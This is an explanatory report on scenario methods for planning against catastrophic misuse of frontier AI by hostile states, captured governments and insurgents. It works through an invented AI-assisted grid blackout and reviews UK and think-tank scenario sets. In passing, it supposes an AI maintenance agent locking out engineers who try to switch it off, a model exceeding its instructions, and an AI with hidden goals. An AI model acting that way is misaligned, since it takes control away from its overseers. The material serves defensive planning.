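# Scenario methods for catastrophic misuse of frontier AI by hostile states and groups

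## What is a misuse scenario, and who are the actors in it?

A misuse scenario is a structured account of how people could deliberately use an AI system to do harm, with no claim that they will. Analysts in governments, research institutes and AI companies write such accounts about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They do so because the catastrophes that worry them have never happened, so they have no past cases to count. Military planners used the method in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, and oil companies took it up in the 1970s.

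In this invented example, an armed separatist group downloads an AI model that anyone can run and installs it on rented computers. Over five months, its members use the model to break into the control systems of the national electricity grid. In January, the power fails across half the country for nineteen days. About 4,000 people die, most of them in unheated homes and in hospitals whose generators have run out of fuel. A neighbouring state had been paying the group. The government accuses that state of ordering the attack and moves troops to the border.

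The writer of this scenario claims only that each step could follow from the one before, given what such a group has and wants. A forecaster would instead estimate a probability, such as a 1 percent chance that, before the end of 2030, a non-state group uses an AI model to cause a blackout lasting more than a week. The forecast would leave out the troops and the hospitals, because every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told, even though it makes the story easier to picture.

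A threat model is a description of who could cause a harm, with what access and abilities, and through which steps. For the blackout, it would include a few dozen people without a specialist in grid control, a downloaded model, rented computers, and the stages of preparation, intrusion and disruption, so that defenders can see where to stop the attack. In a tabletop game, people play the decision-makers, here the interior minister, the head of the grid and a representative of the neighbouring state. The organiser gives them the limited information they would have on day three and records what they decide. RAND, the American research institute where the scenario method began, now runs games about AI crises.

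### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse requires intent to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) defines its subject loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. A blackout that someone deliberately used AI to cause would be misuse, but a blackout could also happen without that intent. The grid operator's software might misread a surge in demand and shut down the lines, which would be an accident. Or an AI agent that the operator uses for maintenance might act against its users' wishes by locking out the engineers who try to switch it off.

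*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe in separating misuse from accidents and from "structural" risks, which arise from the interaction of economic, political and social forces. It classes harm from an AI system with its own goals as an accident, since no human wanted the result. Structural risks are the most easily confused with misuse by states. For example, two governments might hand their cyber defences to automated systems, and a minor intrusion might then turn into a war that neither wanted. Although both governments used AI in a conflict, this is not misuse in the sense meant here. Brundage and colleagues left this kind of escalation out of their study, though they called it real and urgent.

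Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. Suppose the separatists tell their model to cut the power to one army base, and the model cuts it to half the country. The case begins as misuse because the group intended harm, but most of the deaths follow from a loss of control. A scenario writer has to mark where misuse becomes loss of control, because different measures are needed to keep the group away from the model and to keep the model to its instructions.

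### The three actors

A foreign hostile state is a government that attacks another country's people or institutions, through its own agencies or others it directs. A captured government is one that a single faction or leader has taken control of, by a coup or by removing legal checks from within. It can most easily harm its own citizens. An insurgent group is an organised non-state group that uses violence against a government. Analysts often treat terrorist groups together with insurgents.

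The blackout is hard to classify under these definitions because a state paid the group. The answer depends on who chose the target and who held the model. If the neighbour gave money but did not know of the attack in advance, the actor is an insurgent group with a foreign patron. If the neighbour's intelligence service supplied the model and picked the grid, the actor is a hostile state and the group is its instrument. The victim may be unable to tell which. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make attacks harder to attribute, and they noted that even a government with good evidence may withhold it to protect its sources. A scenario therefore needs separate entries for who did it and whom the victim blames, because in the example the troop movements depend on the blame.

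If an insurgency wins and takes over the ministries, it stops being a non-state group and gains a treasury, security services and legal power over companies. It makes sense to specify in the scenario when this happens and to treat the victors as a government from then on. They do not fit the definition of a captured government neatly, because they conquered the state from outside. But if they use the state's resources against the population, the analysis of captured governments applies well enough, because the resources and the victims are the same.

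An elected leader who removes checks lawfully is a harder case. A president with a large majority might pack the constitutional court, abolish term limits and put the election commission under a loyal minister, each time by a valid vote. The definition still covers this case because it depends on whether any court, legislature or electorate can still stop the leader, not on whether the leader broke the law. But no single date marks the change, and for much of the process both the supporters who call it reform and the opponents who call it capture can point to facts. An honest scenario writer names the check whose loss she treats as decisive, so that readers who disagree can dispute that choice.

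The categories also depend on where one stands. A captured government that attacks its neighbour is, for the neighbour, a foreign hostile state.

### What counts as catastrophic

Three American states have set numerical thresholds for catastrophic AI risk in law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, has the same thresholds. So does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a stage before final passage. The enacted Illinois definition is "virtually identical" to the other two, according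 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The threshold of 50 people was negotiated down from more than 100 in an earlier draft of the California bill, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed.

The body count is only half of the definition. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
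- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The invented blackout killed 4,000 people, eighty times the threshold. But on a plain reading, the risk of such an attack is not a "catastrophic risk" under these laws if the separatists steered the model day by day. In that case the attack had human supervision, the weapon was none of the four kinds, and the model never escaped anyone's control. The laws cover some misuse and some loss of control, but they don't always cover a cyberattack that people direct closely.

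All three texts also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government". This matters a great deal for scenarios about captured governments, because the exclusion would exempt leaders who dismantled the checks on their power lawfully. A junta that seized Washington by force would not be exempt, at least until it rewrote the law, because its acts would be unlawful. The definition also doesn't cover political harm as such, so a faction that used AI surveillance to end free elections without killing anyone would fall well outside it.

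Researchers often use "catastrophic" for much larger harms. Koessler and Schuett use "catastrophic risk" loosely for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and they include human extinction. Several million deaths is tens of thousands of times the legal threshold, so evidence that a group could kill sixty people with a model's help is weak evidence that it could kill six million. The difference in scale also affects the claim that such catastrophes lack precedent. Bombings and industrial accidents have killed more than fifty people many times, so at the lower scale only the use of an AI model is new. At the higher scale, the size of the harm would also be new for almost any non-state group.

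### Who can get hold of a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests, so it can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns and close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and once someone has downloaded them, it can do none of this and cannot recall the copy.

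This difference largely determines what an insurgent group can do. Such a group cannot train a frontier model, so it depends on what developers release or on what it can do through a customer account without being noticed. A hostile state has more options. It may train its own model, download an open one, use accounts under false names or steal the weights of a closed one. California law requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" if it leads to death or injury. A captured government may not need to steal anything if the developer's offices are on its territory, because it can order, buy or seize what it wants. Safeguards that depend on the developer being free to refuse will stop working if the developer loses that freedom.

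Brundage and colleagues observed that attackers usually find software and scientific findings much easier to obtain than hardware, and that other researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. They thought it would probably be difficult to limit the spread of a dangerous development, and they proposed research into licensing access through a central provider. Researchers in proliferation studies examine how weapons, or the means to make them, spread to new holders, and they start with who acquires them. Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model can acquire one.

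### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

People face risk in the strict sense when they know the possible outcomes and the odds of each. Grid operators face this kind of risk from winter storms, because they have long records of how often storms cut the power and for how long. Analysts face uncertainty with known outcomes when they try to predict how a neighbouring state will respond to troops on its border. They can list what it may do, such as negotiate, mobilise or wait, but they have no record from which to compute the odds. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, or cannot even list what might happen.

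Most questions about catastrophic misuse of AI belong to the last kind, though some parts of them do not. Testers can measure how much a given model helps with a given task, but they cannot measure in the same way whether a group that does not yet exist will want to use it. Koessler and Schuett write that AI catastrophes have never happened before and most likely will not happen twice. They therefore prefer qualitative techniques, but they think companies should at least try to quantify the danger. Risk managers use the word "risk" more broadly, for the possibility of any undesired event, so a statute can refer to "catastrophic risk" without anyone having calculated the odds.

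### From RAND to the AI companies

Historians usually credit the method to Herman Kahn, who worked for the American military at RAND in the 1950s. Kahn described possible futures in stories written as if by people living in them, and he called the stories scenarios. He wrote about nuclear war, for which planners had no relevant past to extrapolate from, and became notorious for being willing to describe such a war as winnable. In France, Gaston Berger developed a related practice, *la prospective*, in which planners describe a desirable future and use it to guide policy.

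The oil company Shell made the method respectable in business. From 1971, Pierre Wack and his fellow planners presented several possible futures to managers who were used to a single forecast. One of those futures included a sharp rise in the price of oil, and the oil shock followed in 1973. Shell's approach later became known as "intuitive logics". People who know a field discuss which forces drive events and use judgement, without computed probabilities, to work out why each story would unfold as it does. More formal methods developed alongside it, including morphological analysis, in which analysts combine the possible values of every factor and discard the combinations that are inconsistent. However, there is little evidence that scenarios improve decisions. Much of it is anecdotal and comes from Shell itself, which has an interest in presenting its planning before 1973 as a success.

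A workshop at Oxford in February 2017 introduced the method to the study of AI misuse. Its participants were specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Brundage and 25 co-authors published the resulting report a year later. They considered only technology that had at least been demonstrated or was plausible within five years, and they used the properties of AI systems to infer how threats would change. A trained system can do some tasks more cheaply than a person can, and its owner can run many copies. More actors can then afford an attack, and those who already could can attack more often. AI can also let attackers stay anonymous and far from their victims, which may make them more willing to strike.

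"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence: Forecasting, Prevention, and Mitigation" illustrated misuse with short stories. In one, criminals use an AI profile of an administrator to choose a brochure about model trains as bait, and she loses her password after opening it. In another, ransomware infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people pay 300 euros each. In a third, a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister. In a fourth, a police officer comes to a man's workplace because a prediction system has flagged him for planning a protest. The paper warned that these were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might prove technically impossible within five years. Its authors knew of no publicly documented attack with AI, so they based the digital scenarios on experiments by security researchers and on inference.

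Most of the harms are small by later standards. Only the ransomware would reach a billion dollars (ten million payments of 300 euros make 3 billion), and the killing of the minister would cause far fewer than fifty deaths. The 2018 report studies malicious use in general and gives catastrophe little attention. The protester's story is its closest example of a captured government, but the reader never learns whether the government has been captured or is just using bad software.

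In 2023, Koessler and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, addressed catastrophic risk directly. They started from an international standard for risk assessment, added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and narrowed more than a hundred techniques to ten that AI companies could use. One of the ten was scenario analysis, which they rated "recommended", the middle of three grades. They gave the top grade to risk typologies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, in which experts give forecasts through a structured procedure.

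In Koessler and Schuett's version of the method, a company picks the forces that matter most to a question, combines them into several consistent futures, writes a story for each, and looks for the dangers in each story. It can also start from an emergency, such as the leak of a model, and ask what people might do with the model. Koessler and Schuett valued the method because it makes planners consider several futures and gives them warning signs to watch for. They also acknowledged that there is little evidence that scenarios made this way come true, and that the technique offers no guidance on which forces to choose, so the results depend heavily on who takes part. Most of their examples concern a company's surroundings, such as competition, regulation and relations between the United States and China, and attackers appear mainly in the example of the leaked model.

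This kind of risk assessment has since become part of a voluntary code through which developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, commits signatories to identify a model's systemic risks, analyse them, judge whether they are acceptable and reduce them if they are not, all before the model goes on the market. The independent experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, offers developers a template for the safety framework the code requires, with sample wording for "systemic risk scenarios".

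## How is a set of scenarios chosen and turned into plans?

A ministry or an AI developer could write thousands of scenarios about misuse but can prepare for only a few. Analysts therefore choose a scenario set, a group of scenarios picked together to differ in stated ways. They usually begin with critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome and are hard to predict. Many then use morphological analysis to discard inconsistent combinations of these factors. Planners test their plans only against the remaining scenarios, so a bad choice at this stage is hard to notice later.

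### From 32 combinations to five

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes a four-step method. The office, which advises British ministers on science, carried out the steps quickly in 2023 to have results for the AI Safety Summit Britain hosted that November.

The team began with desk research and expert workshops. It consulted more than 70 people from companies, universities and government over the whole project. It identified 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

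Next, the team gave each factor two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For access, for example, one outcome was that big technology firms own most models, and the other was that start-ups and open-source developers run many of them. Two outcomes for each of five factors give 32 combinations. The office admitted that limiting each factor to two outcomes was unrealistic, but it needed a manageable number of combinations and added detail back later.

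In the third step, the team checked whether each pair of outcomes could occur together. Ruling out one pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can still take any value. Ruling out three or four pairs can remove more than half. The checks left 13 combinations, and experts then voted for the five they found diverse and interesting enough. The team had excluded 19 futures it judged implausible or incoherent, and the vote eliminated another 8 only because the experts preferred others.

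Finally, the team wrote a narrative for each of the five and scored it from 1 to 5 on every factor.

Consistency checks can keep a combination that experts find less natural than its opposite, because it is still possible. The experts thought poor international cooperation fitted best with unsafe AI, but two of the final five scenarios combine poor cooperation with high safety: "AI Disrupts the Workforce" (cooperation 1, safety 5) and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" (cooperation 2, safety 4). Taking the five as the most likely of the 32 would therefore be a mistake.

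Misuse is prominent in two of the summaries. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through both misuse and accidents. In "AI 'Wild West'", many different actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and tools built for malicious use become more common. Both scenarios have the highest score for open access. The office left out benign futures to give policymakers problems to solve, so the set's pessimism is not evidence about how AI will turn out.

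### The five worlds of 2026

The Government Office for Science published a second edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. The office kept the framework, rewrote the evidence and the stories, and made labour displacement a separate factor. The six factors are now capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Each has a five-point scale, with its ends set relative to the present and to what could change by 2030. A world that scores 1 on capability therefore still has much better AI than today's, and a world that scores 5 on security still has some malicious use. The factors can combine in 15,625 ways, too many for any panel to check one by one, so the choice of worlds rests more on judgement than it did with a table of 32 combinations.

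All five worlds include misuse, mostly in the security part of each narrative. In the table, 5 means the most open access and the best security.

| World | Access | Security | How misuse enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | 4 | Hostile states send AI agents to persuade voters online. Cyberattacks with AI are common, but defences generally keep pace. |
| Open Frontier | 5 | 2 | Users can easily strip the safeguards from open-weight models. States and criminal groups attack often, with AI that can run a cyber campaign for weeks. |
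| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Malicious use continues, but defensive AI stops most large-scale threats. Allies suspect some governments of evading shared safety standards. |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 4 | Open-weight models lag about 18 months behind the best and still help attackers significantly. AI in payment systems raises the damage a cyberattack can do. |
| Take-Off | 2 | 1 | The main danger is an AI system with hidden goals. Terrorists who obtained the underlying technology could also do severe harm. |

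In 2023 the office counted the level of misuse as part of how people use AI. In 2026 it put malicious use under security, together with whether models do what their developers intend and stay under human control. Because one score now covers all of these, some kinds of misuse are hard to represent. A government captured from within would want a model that obeys perfectly, and it could do more with a more reliable model. That world should score 5 for control and 1 for misuse, but a single score can't show both. None of the five worlds centres on such a government. Take-Off comes closest, because in it a partnership between the US government and the leading companies holds extreme power and controls access to the best systems.

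The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for the worlds. It also leaves out any policy response by the UK government, so that officials can add their own and see what changes. In the first edition, the office said it was implausible that Britain would do nothing before 2030, so the worlds are deliberately incomplete. Because they contain no new action by the British government, they have little room for misuse in which that government turns AI against its own citizens.

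Officials can use the scenarios in three ways. In backcasting, they describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there. In stress testing, they run a policy through all five scenarios and look for where it fails. They can also add a shock, such as discovering that a safety check everyone trusted doesn't work.

Suppose an interior ministry plans to stop terrorists from using AI by asking developers to monitor customer accounts and report suspicious requests. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, so the plan could cover most use if they agree to help a foreign government. In Open Frontier, where attackers do more damage, the plan fails because anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best and run it without an account. Even without knowing which scenario is coming, the ministry can see that it also needs a plan for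 attacks whose preparation it cannot observe.

Departments make a further selection among the worlds. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was reasonable for its questions about how the health system adopts AI and who captures the value. But the department left out Open Frontier, in which hostile actors frequently disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital planner who used the department's three worlds to prepare for cyberattacks would lack the most useful world for that purpose.

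### The Centre for Future Generations' 512 combinations

Between August 2024 and April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, collected 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept the nine that were most independent of one another. It dropped factors that act mainly through others, such as a global recession, and factors that mainly result from others, such as job losses.

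Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For misuse, the question is whether the guardrails in closed frontier models and biological design tools can prevent large-scale harm. The team defined large-scale harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or a change of more than 3 percent in election outcomes. The threshold for deaths is 20,000 times the one in California's law, and the threshold for damage is 100 times as high. The election criterion covers political harm, which that law leaves out.

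Nine yes-or-no factors make 512 combinations. The team examined the factors in pairs and triplets, struck out combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions, and grouped the rest into about ten typical cases. Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts. The Centre excluded people with direct ties to industry, whereas the British office's advisers and reviewers in 2026 included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. Both the Centre and the British office decided not to give likelihoods.

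Because the Centre for Future Generations published reasons for several deletions, a reader can argue with them. The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. So when powerful open weights lead to disaster in these scenarios, that reflects what the team wanted policymakers to think about and is no evidence of how often it would happen. (The coded pair printed beside this explanation is open weights with failed guardrails. By the Centre's own definitions that is the misuse case, so the code and the wording disagree.)

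For worlds without an international agreement, the Centre also ruled out any in which one developer leads all its competitors by at least a year while the best American developer leads the best Chinese one by less than a year. These conditions contradict each other if the leader is American, but both are true if the leader is Chinese, because the best American developer is then behind. The deletion therefore relies on an unstated forecast that, without an agreement, no Chinese developer will lead all its competitors by a year or more.

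The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* turned the cases into five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one actor dominates it. Misuse is the main threat in the ending called "Decentralised mayhem". An American company publishes the weights of a capable model with protections against malicious retraining. A research collective breaks the protections, altered copies spread, and ransomware hits retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China pass laws against publishing models above a certain size, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

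In the "Diplomacy" scenario, a company's filters detect 95 percent of attempts to bypass its safeguards, but the company warns that one successful bypass could let a terrorist group make a biological weapon. The United States and China then agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public. In one of the two endings, a government outside an international treaty tries to steal a model from a licensed company. The theft fails, but investigators discover that two researchers were blackmailed into revealing important technical ideas.

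The governments in these stories pass laws, set up agencies and make mistakes, so readers can see how a response might go wrong. Readers of the British worlds cannot see this for Britain's own response. But it is harder to test a new policy in a story whose writers have already decided what governments do.

### A small example

An analyst can work through the whole procedure on one page. For example, the actor could be a captured government or an insurgent group, it could have exclusive access to a leading model or use an open-weight model, and the harm could begin gradually or suddenly. These options give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases.

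| Actor and access | Gradual onset | Sudden onset |
|---|---|---|
| Captured government, exclusive access | A ruling party spends years using the model to watch opponents and prepare prosecutions. | Coup leaders take over the developer's offices in one night and put the model to work. |
| Captured government, open-weight model | A state with no AI company of its own slowly extends surveillance with a downloaded model. | A junta uses a downloaded model to replace officials who have walked out in protest. |
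| Insurgent group, open-weight model | A group prepares for months before it disrupts the power grid. | A group attacks within days of a new model's release. |
| Insurgent group, exclusive access | Struck out | Struck out |

The analyst strikes out the last row, leaving six cases, because an insurgent group cannot train a frontier model and no developer would give it sole use of one. This assumes that the model's weights are secure, so it fails if someone steals them for the group or an employee hands them over.

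The deletion also distorts the plans that follow. If the analyst uses the six cases to compare defences, guarding the weights against insurgents will appear useless, because no insurgent in the set obtains a closed model. But the analyst left out such cases because the weights were well guarded. A government that cut its security budget because of this result would make those cases plausible again.

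A better table would treat theft separately. A thief doesn't have strictly exclusive access, because the developer still has the original. Adding "a stolen copy" as a third kind of access gives 12 cases, or 10 without the two in which insurgents have exclusive access. The Centre for Future Generations faced the same problem with its nine factors. It treated poor security at AI companies as an upstream cause that matters mainly because leaks make powerful open models more likely and help China to catch up. It counted a model as open-weight only if its weights were publicly available, so a group that stole a model and kept it secret wouldn't fit its categories.

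The analyst will have to delete some cases from any table, but can write the assumption behind each deletion next to the case, together with the event that would return it to the table, such as a confirmed theft of model weights.

### What older lists left out

Governments drew up scenario sets for other disasters long before they worried about AI. In the mid-2000s, American officials derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 National Planning Scenarios. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist threats. If planners count how many scenarios call for each capability, one that helps only against terrorism can score up to 12, while one that helps only in other emergencies can score at most 3. This imbalance can arise without anyone deciding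 that terrorism deserves four times the attention. The set also stayed fixed, and it kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

Britain made a different mistake before COVID-19. Officials had picked the right kind of disaster, with pandemic influenza at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but their preparations did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues say this made the response ineffective, though that may attribute too much to one cause. A later official review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks depend on one another. Planners would make the equivalent error for AI if they prepared for cyberattacks but assumed that every attacker needs a customer account.

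A risk register ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, and officials need rules to limit its length. The assessment behind the British register excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Such rules are hard to apply to catastrophic misuse of AI because officials must estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened. One expert may put it at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in a million. The threshold lies between these estimates, so whether the risk is included depends on which expert officials consult.

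Dividing a danger into more detailed scenarios can also push each one below the floor. If the yearly chance of some catastrophic AI attack is 1 in 5,000, it is well above the floor. But if analysts divide this danger into 50 equally likely scenarios, each has a chance of 1 in 250,000 and drops off the list, although the total danger is the same. The two-year limit excludes other cases, because gradually capturing a government may take much longer, as may building the means to resist it. Some published forecasts put extreme risks from AI well above the floor, so if officials accepted those forecasts, the floor alone would not exclude the risks. But the British register also treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that makes other problems worse, so it contains no sudden AI emergency for which a department must prepare a response.

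### Planning by capability

Officials can avoid part of this difficulty by asking what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without first deciding which crisis is most likely. Defence and emergency planners already use this approach, called capability-based planning. Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, for example, covered 23 national response capabilities. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues, a small team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, tried to apply capability-based planning to AI.

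The team chose four threat classes: concentration of power, loss of control, AI with biology, and AI with cyberattacks. Within each class, they defined three binary axes and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For concentration of power, the axes are whether someone intends the outcome, whether the actor is authorised to use the AI for that purpose, and whether the AI acts alone or a human approves the decisive step. The biology class uses intent, authorisation and how concentrated access is. The cyber class uses intent, concentration and autonomy. The loss of control class uses concentration, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself.

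When several scenarios fitted one combination, the team chose the most severe. Eight scenarios in each of four classes should make 32, but the paper gives a total of 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations probably had no scenario.

These axes partly guard against the American error. Intent is an axis in three classes, so half of the scenarios in those classes (12 of the 32 in the full design) should involve someone who wants the harm. The authorisation axis allows for a leader who concentrates power lawfully, whom a list of crimes would miss. But no axis records who the actor is, so a set could satisfy every declared axis and still contain no insurgents, or no foreign states.

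The team then listed 65 government capabilities, each a pair of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates, and gives two scores from 1 to 3:

- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- **Deployable:** a competent government could improvise it in time, without specific preparation.
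- **Necessary:** nothing realistic can replace it, and the response fails without it.
- **Effectiveness:** from 1, no better than doing nothing, to 3, changing the course of the crisis.
- **Externalities:** from 1, a cost in money and effort, to 3, severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

Timing affects the answers, so raters divide each scenario into points in time. They look for the earliest point at which the need exists, a good-faith government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. This works well for a blackout but badly for a captured government, because there the government is the attacker. Whose good faith counts in that case isn't specified in the standard question, so the analyst has to choose, perhaps a court, a parliament or an allied state.

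Governments with different priorities can use the same ratings. Each priority becomes a decision rule, and a capability's score under that rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes the rule.

| Decision rule | Conditions for a pass |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 |
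| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 |
| Worst-case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, and the scenario threatens human existence |

In the invented blackout from the previous section, the government might order hosting companies to shut down the computers that the separatists rent. A rater might judge this necessary but give it 2 for effectiveness, because the group can rent others, and 2 for externalities, because innocent customers lose their service. The order would then pass the no-regret and load-bearing rules but fail the decisive-only and do-no-harm rules. It would also fail the worst-case rule because the harm is national.

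The team weighted all the scenarios equally, because unequal weights would bring back the forecasts it wanted to avoid. It concedes that the mix of scenarios still acts as a hidden weighting, as it did with the 12 American terrorism scenarios.

### What the pilot can bear

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one. They did the rating themselves and also tried out ratings by language models.

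They found that all four threat classes called for a similar range of capabilities but differed in how much of it a government could improvise. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could put together during the crisis was 57 percent for power concentration and 62 percent for loss of control. It was 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyber, where existing institutions could do part of the work. In one power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable. The team suggests that either its list is incomplete or the problem doesn't call for an emergency response. The second explanation seems plausible for many captures of power, which may have no clear moment when an emergency begins.

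Scenarios in the same class differed from one another about as much as the classes did. If this holds up, the lesson is the same as with the influenza plans, and a government that has prepared for "a cyberattack" may have prepared for only one kind. The team also compared its scenarios with the five British worlds and found that each scenario could occur in at least two of the worlds, though the scenarios fitted Take-Off much better than Slow Burn.

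The ranking of capabilities stayed nearly the same under most decision rules, with institutional mobilisation and joint international action near the top. The team infers that a government could start preparing before it has settled how much risk to accept. But some of this agreement arises because the rules overlap. A capability that passes the do-no-harm rule will normally pass the no-regret rule, everything that passes the worst-case rule passes the load-bearing rule, and all four use the same effectiveness threshold. Under the decisive-only rule, which raises that threshold to 3, institutional mobilisation falls to 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, and containing deployed models rises to 0.32, or about nine in 28.

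The pilot can support only limited conclusions. It covered 13 capabilities in 28 scenarios, which make up 364 of the 1,820 combinations in the full grid, or a fifth. The team calls the evidence underpowered and says it does not hold strongly to the results. With at most two raters, the team could notice disagreements but had little basis for resolving them.

The difference between 57 and 38 percent may also reflect what the raters could picture. Public-health bodies and cyber agencies have handled emergencies, so it is easy to imagine them improvising, but few countries have an agency whose job is to stop their own leaders. Courts and legislatures might do it, but the method assumes a generally competent government without specifying who controls it. The result is best treated as a hypothesis for constitutional lawyers and emergency planners to test with many more raters.

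One of the team's proposals is that governments should name a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance. This is easy enough to be worth doing without better numbers. For biology and cyberattacks, it is ordinary good practice. For power concentration, most of the difficulty is in choosing the institution, because a lead body that answers to the head of government would be under the control of the person it may have to stop.

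## How is a single scenario worked out step by step?

A one-line scenario, such as "separatists use AI to black out half the country", is too vague for a defender to act on. An analyst therefore specifies who acts and why, how they get access to a model, which stages of the attack they must complete, what the model adds at each stage, where a defender could intervene, and what harm follows.

In the invented blackout, the actor is a group of a few dozen people with no specialist in grid control. The analyst also has to give the group an aim, because that limits what it would do. Separatists who want to force negotiations might cut the power for a day and threaten to do it again. They would have little reason to cause a nineteen-day blackout that kills people whose support they need. The analyst therefore has to explain why the blackout lasts so long. The group may want to make the country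 ungovernable, or the damage may have spread further than it intended.

The developer cannot intervene because the group runs a downloaded model. If the analyst instead assumes that the group uses a customer account, the developer has a chance to intervene at every stage where the group uses the model.

The table divides the attack into four stages. All the probabilities are invented.

| Stage | What the group must do | What the model adds | Who could stop it | Probability |
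|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Recruit members, raise money and set up the model | Little, because the group can already organise itself | Police, informants, the company that rents out the computers | 0.5 |
| Intrusion | Get into the grid's control systems | A lot, because the group has no specialist | The grid operator's security staff | 0.1 |
| Concealment | Stay unnoticed until January | Some | Security staff, the national cyber agency | 0.2 |
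| Disruption | Cut the power and keep it off for more than a week | Little, because repairs depend on engineers and spare parts | Repair crews, neighbouring grids | 0.1 |

Researchers call the model's contribution "uplift", meaning how much more likely the actor is to succeed with the model than with the tools it would otherwise have. They can measure uplift in trials for some tasks.

The number of deaths depends largely on what happens after the last stage. The same blackout in mild weather would kill far fewer people. Heated public shelters and fuel reserves for hospitals therefore belong in the scenario, even though neither would stop the attack.

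### Forward from the actor, back from the harm

An analyst who builds forward starts with the separatists and asks what they would do next, given their money, skills and aims. She can draw the answers as an event tree, which branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. Building forward keeps the actor realistic, but she may never reach a catastrophe, or may reach only the one she already had in mind.

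A scenario can be built backwards, starting with the harm. In a pre-mortem, participants assume that the failure has happened and explain how it came about. The organiser might tell the grid's managers that it is February and 4,000 people are dead, and ask each manager to write down why. Staff who would hesitate to criticise a plan find it easier to explain a failure that everyone has agreed to assume.

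Planners normally use backcasting to find the steps to a future they want, but it also works for one they fear. It puts the steps in chronological order. If the power is to fail in January after five months of work, the group must have started around August and been inside the control systems before the new year. From those dates, the operator can work out how long it has to notice the group's activity.

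A fault tree is a more formal way to work backwards. The analyst writes the harm at the top and the conditions for it below, joined by "and" or "or". For a blackout to last more than a week, someone must gain control of the grid and repairs must fail. Someone could gain control by remote intrusion or with an employee's help. Each "or" prompts the analyst to look for other ways to reach the same result.

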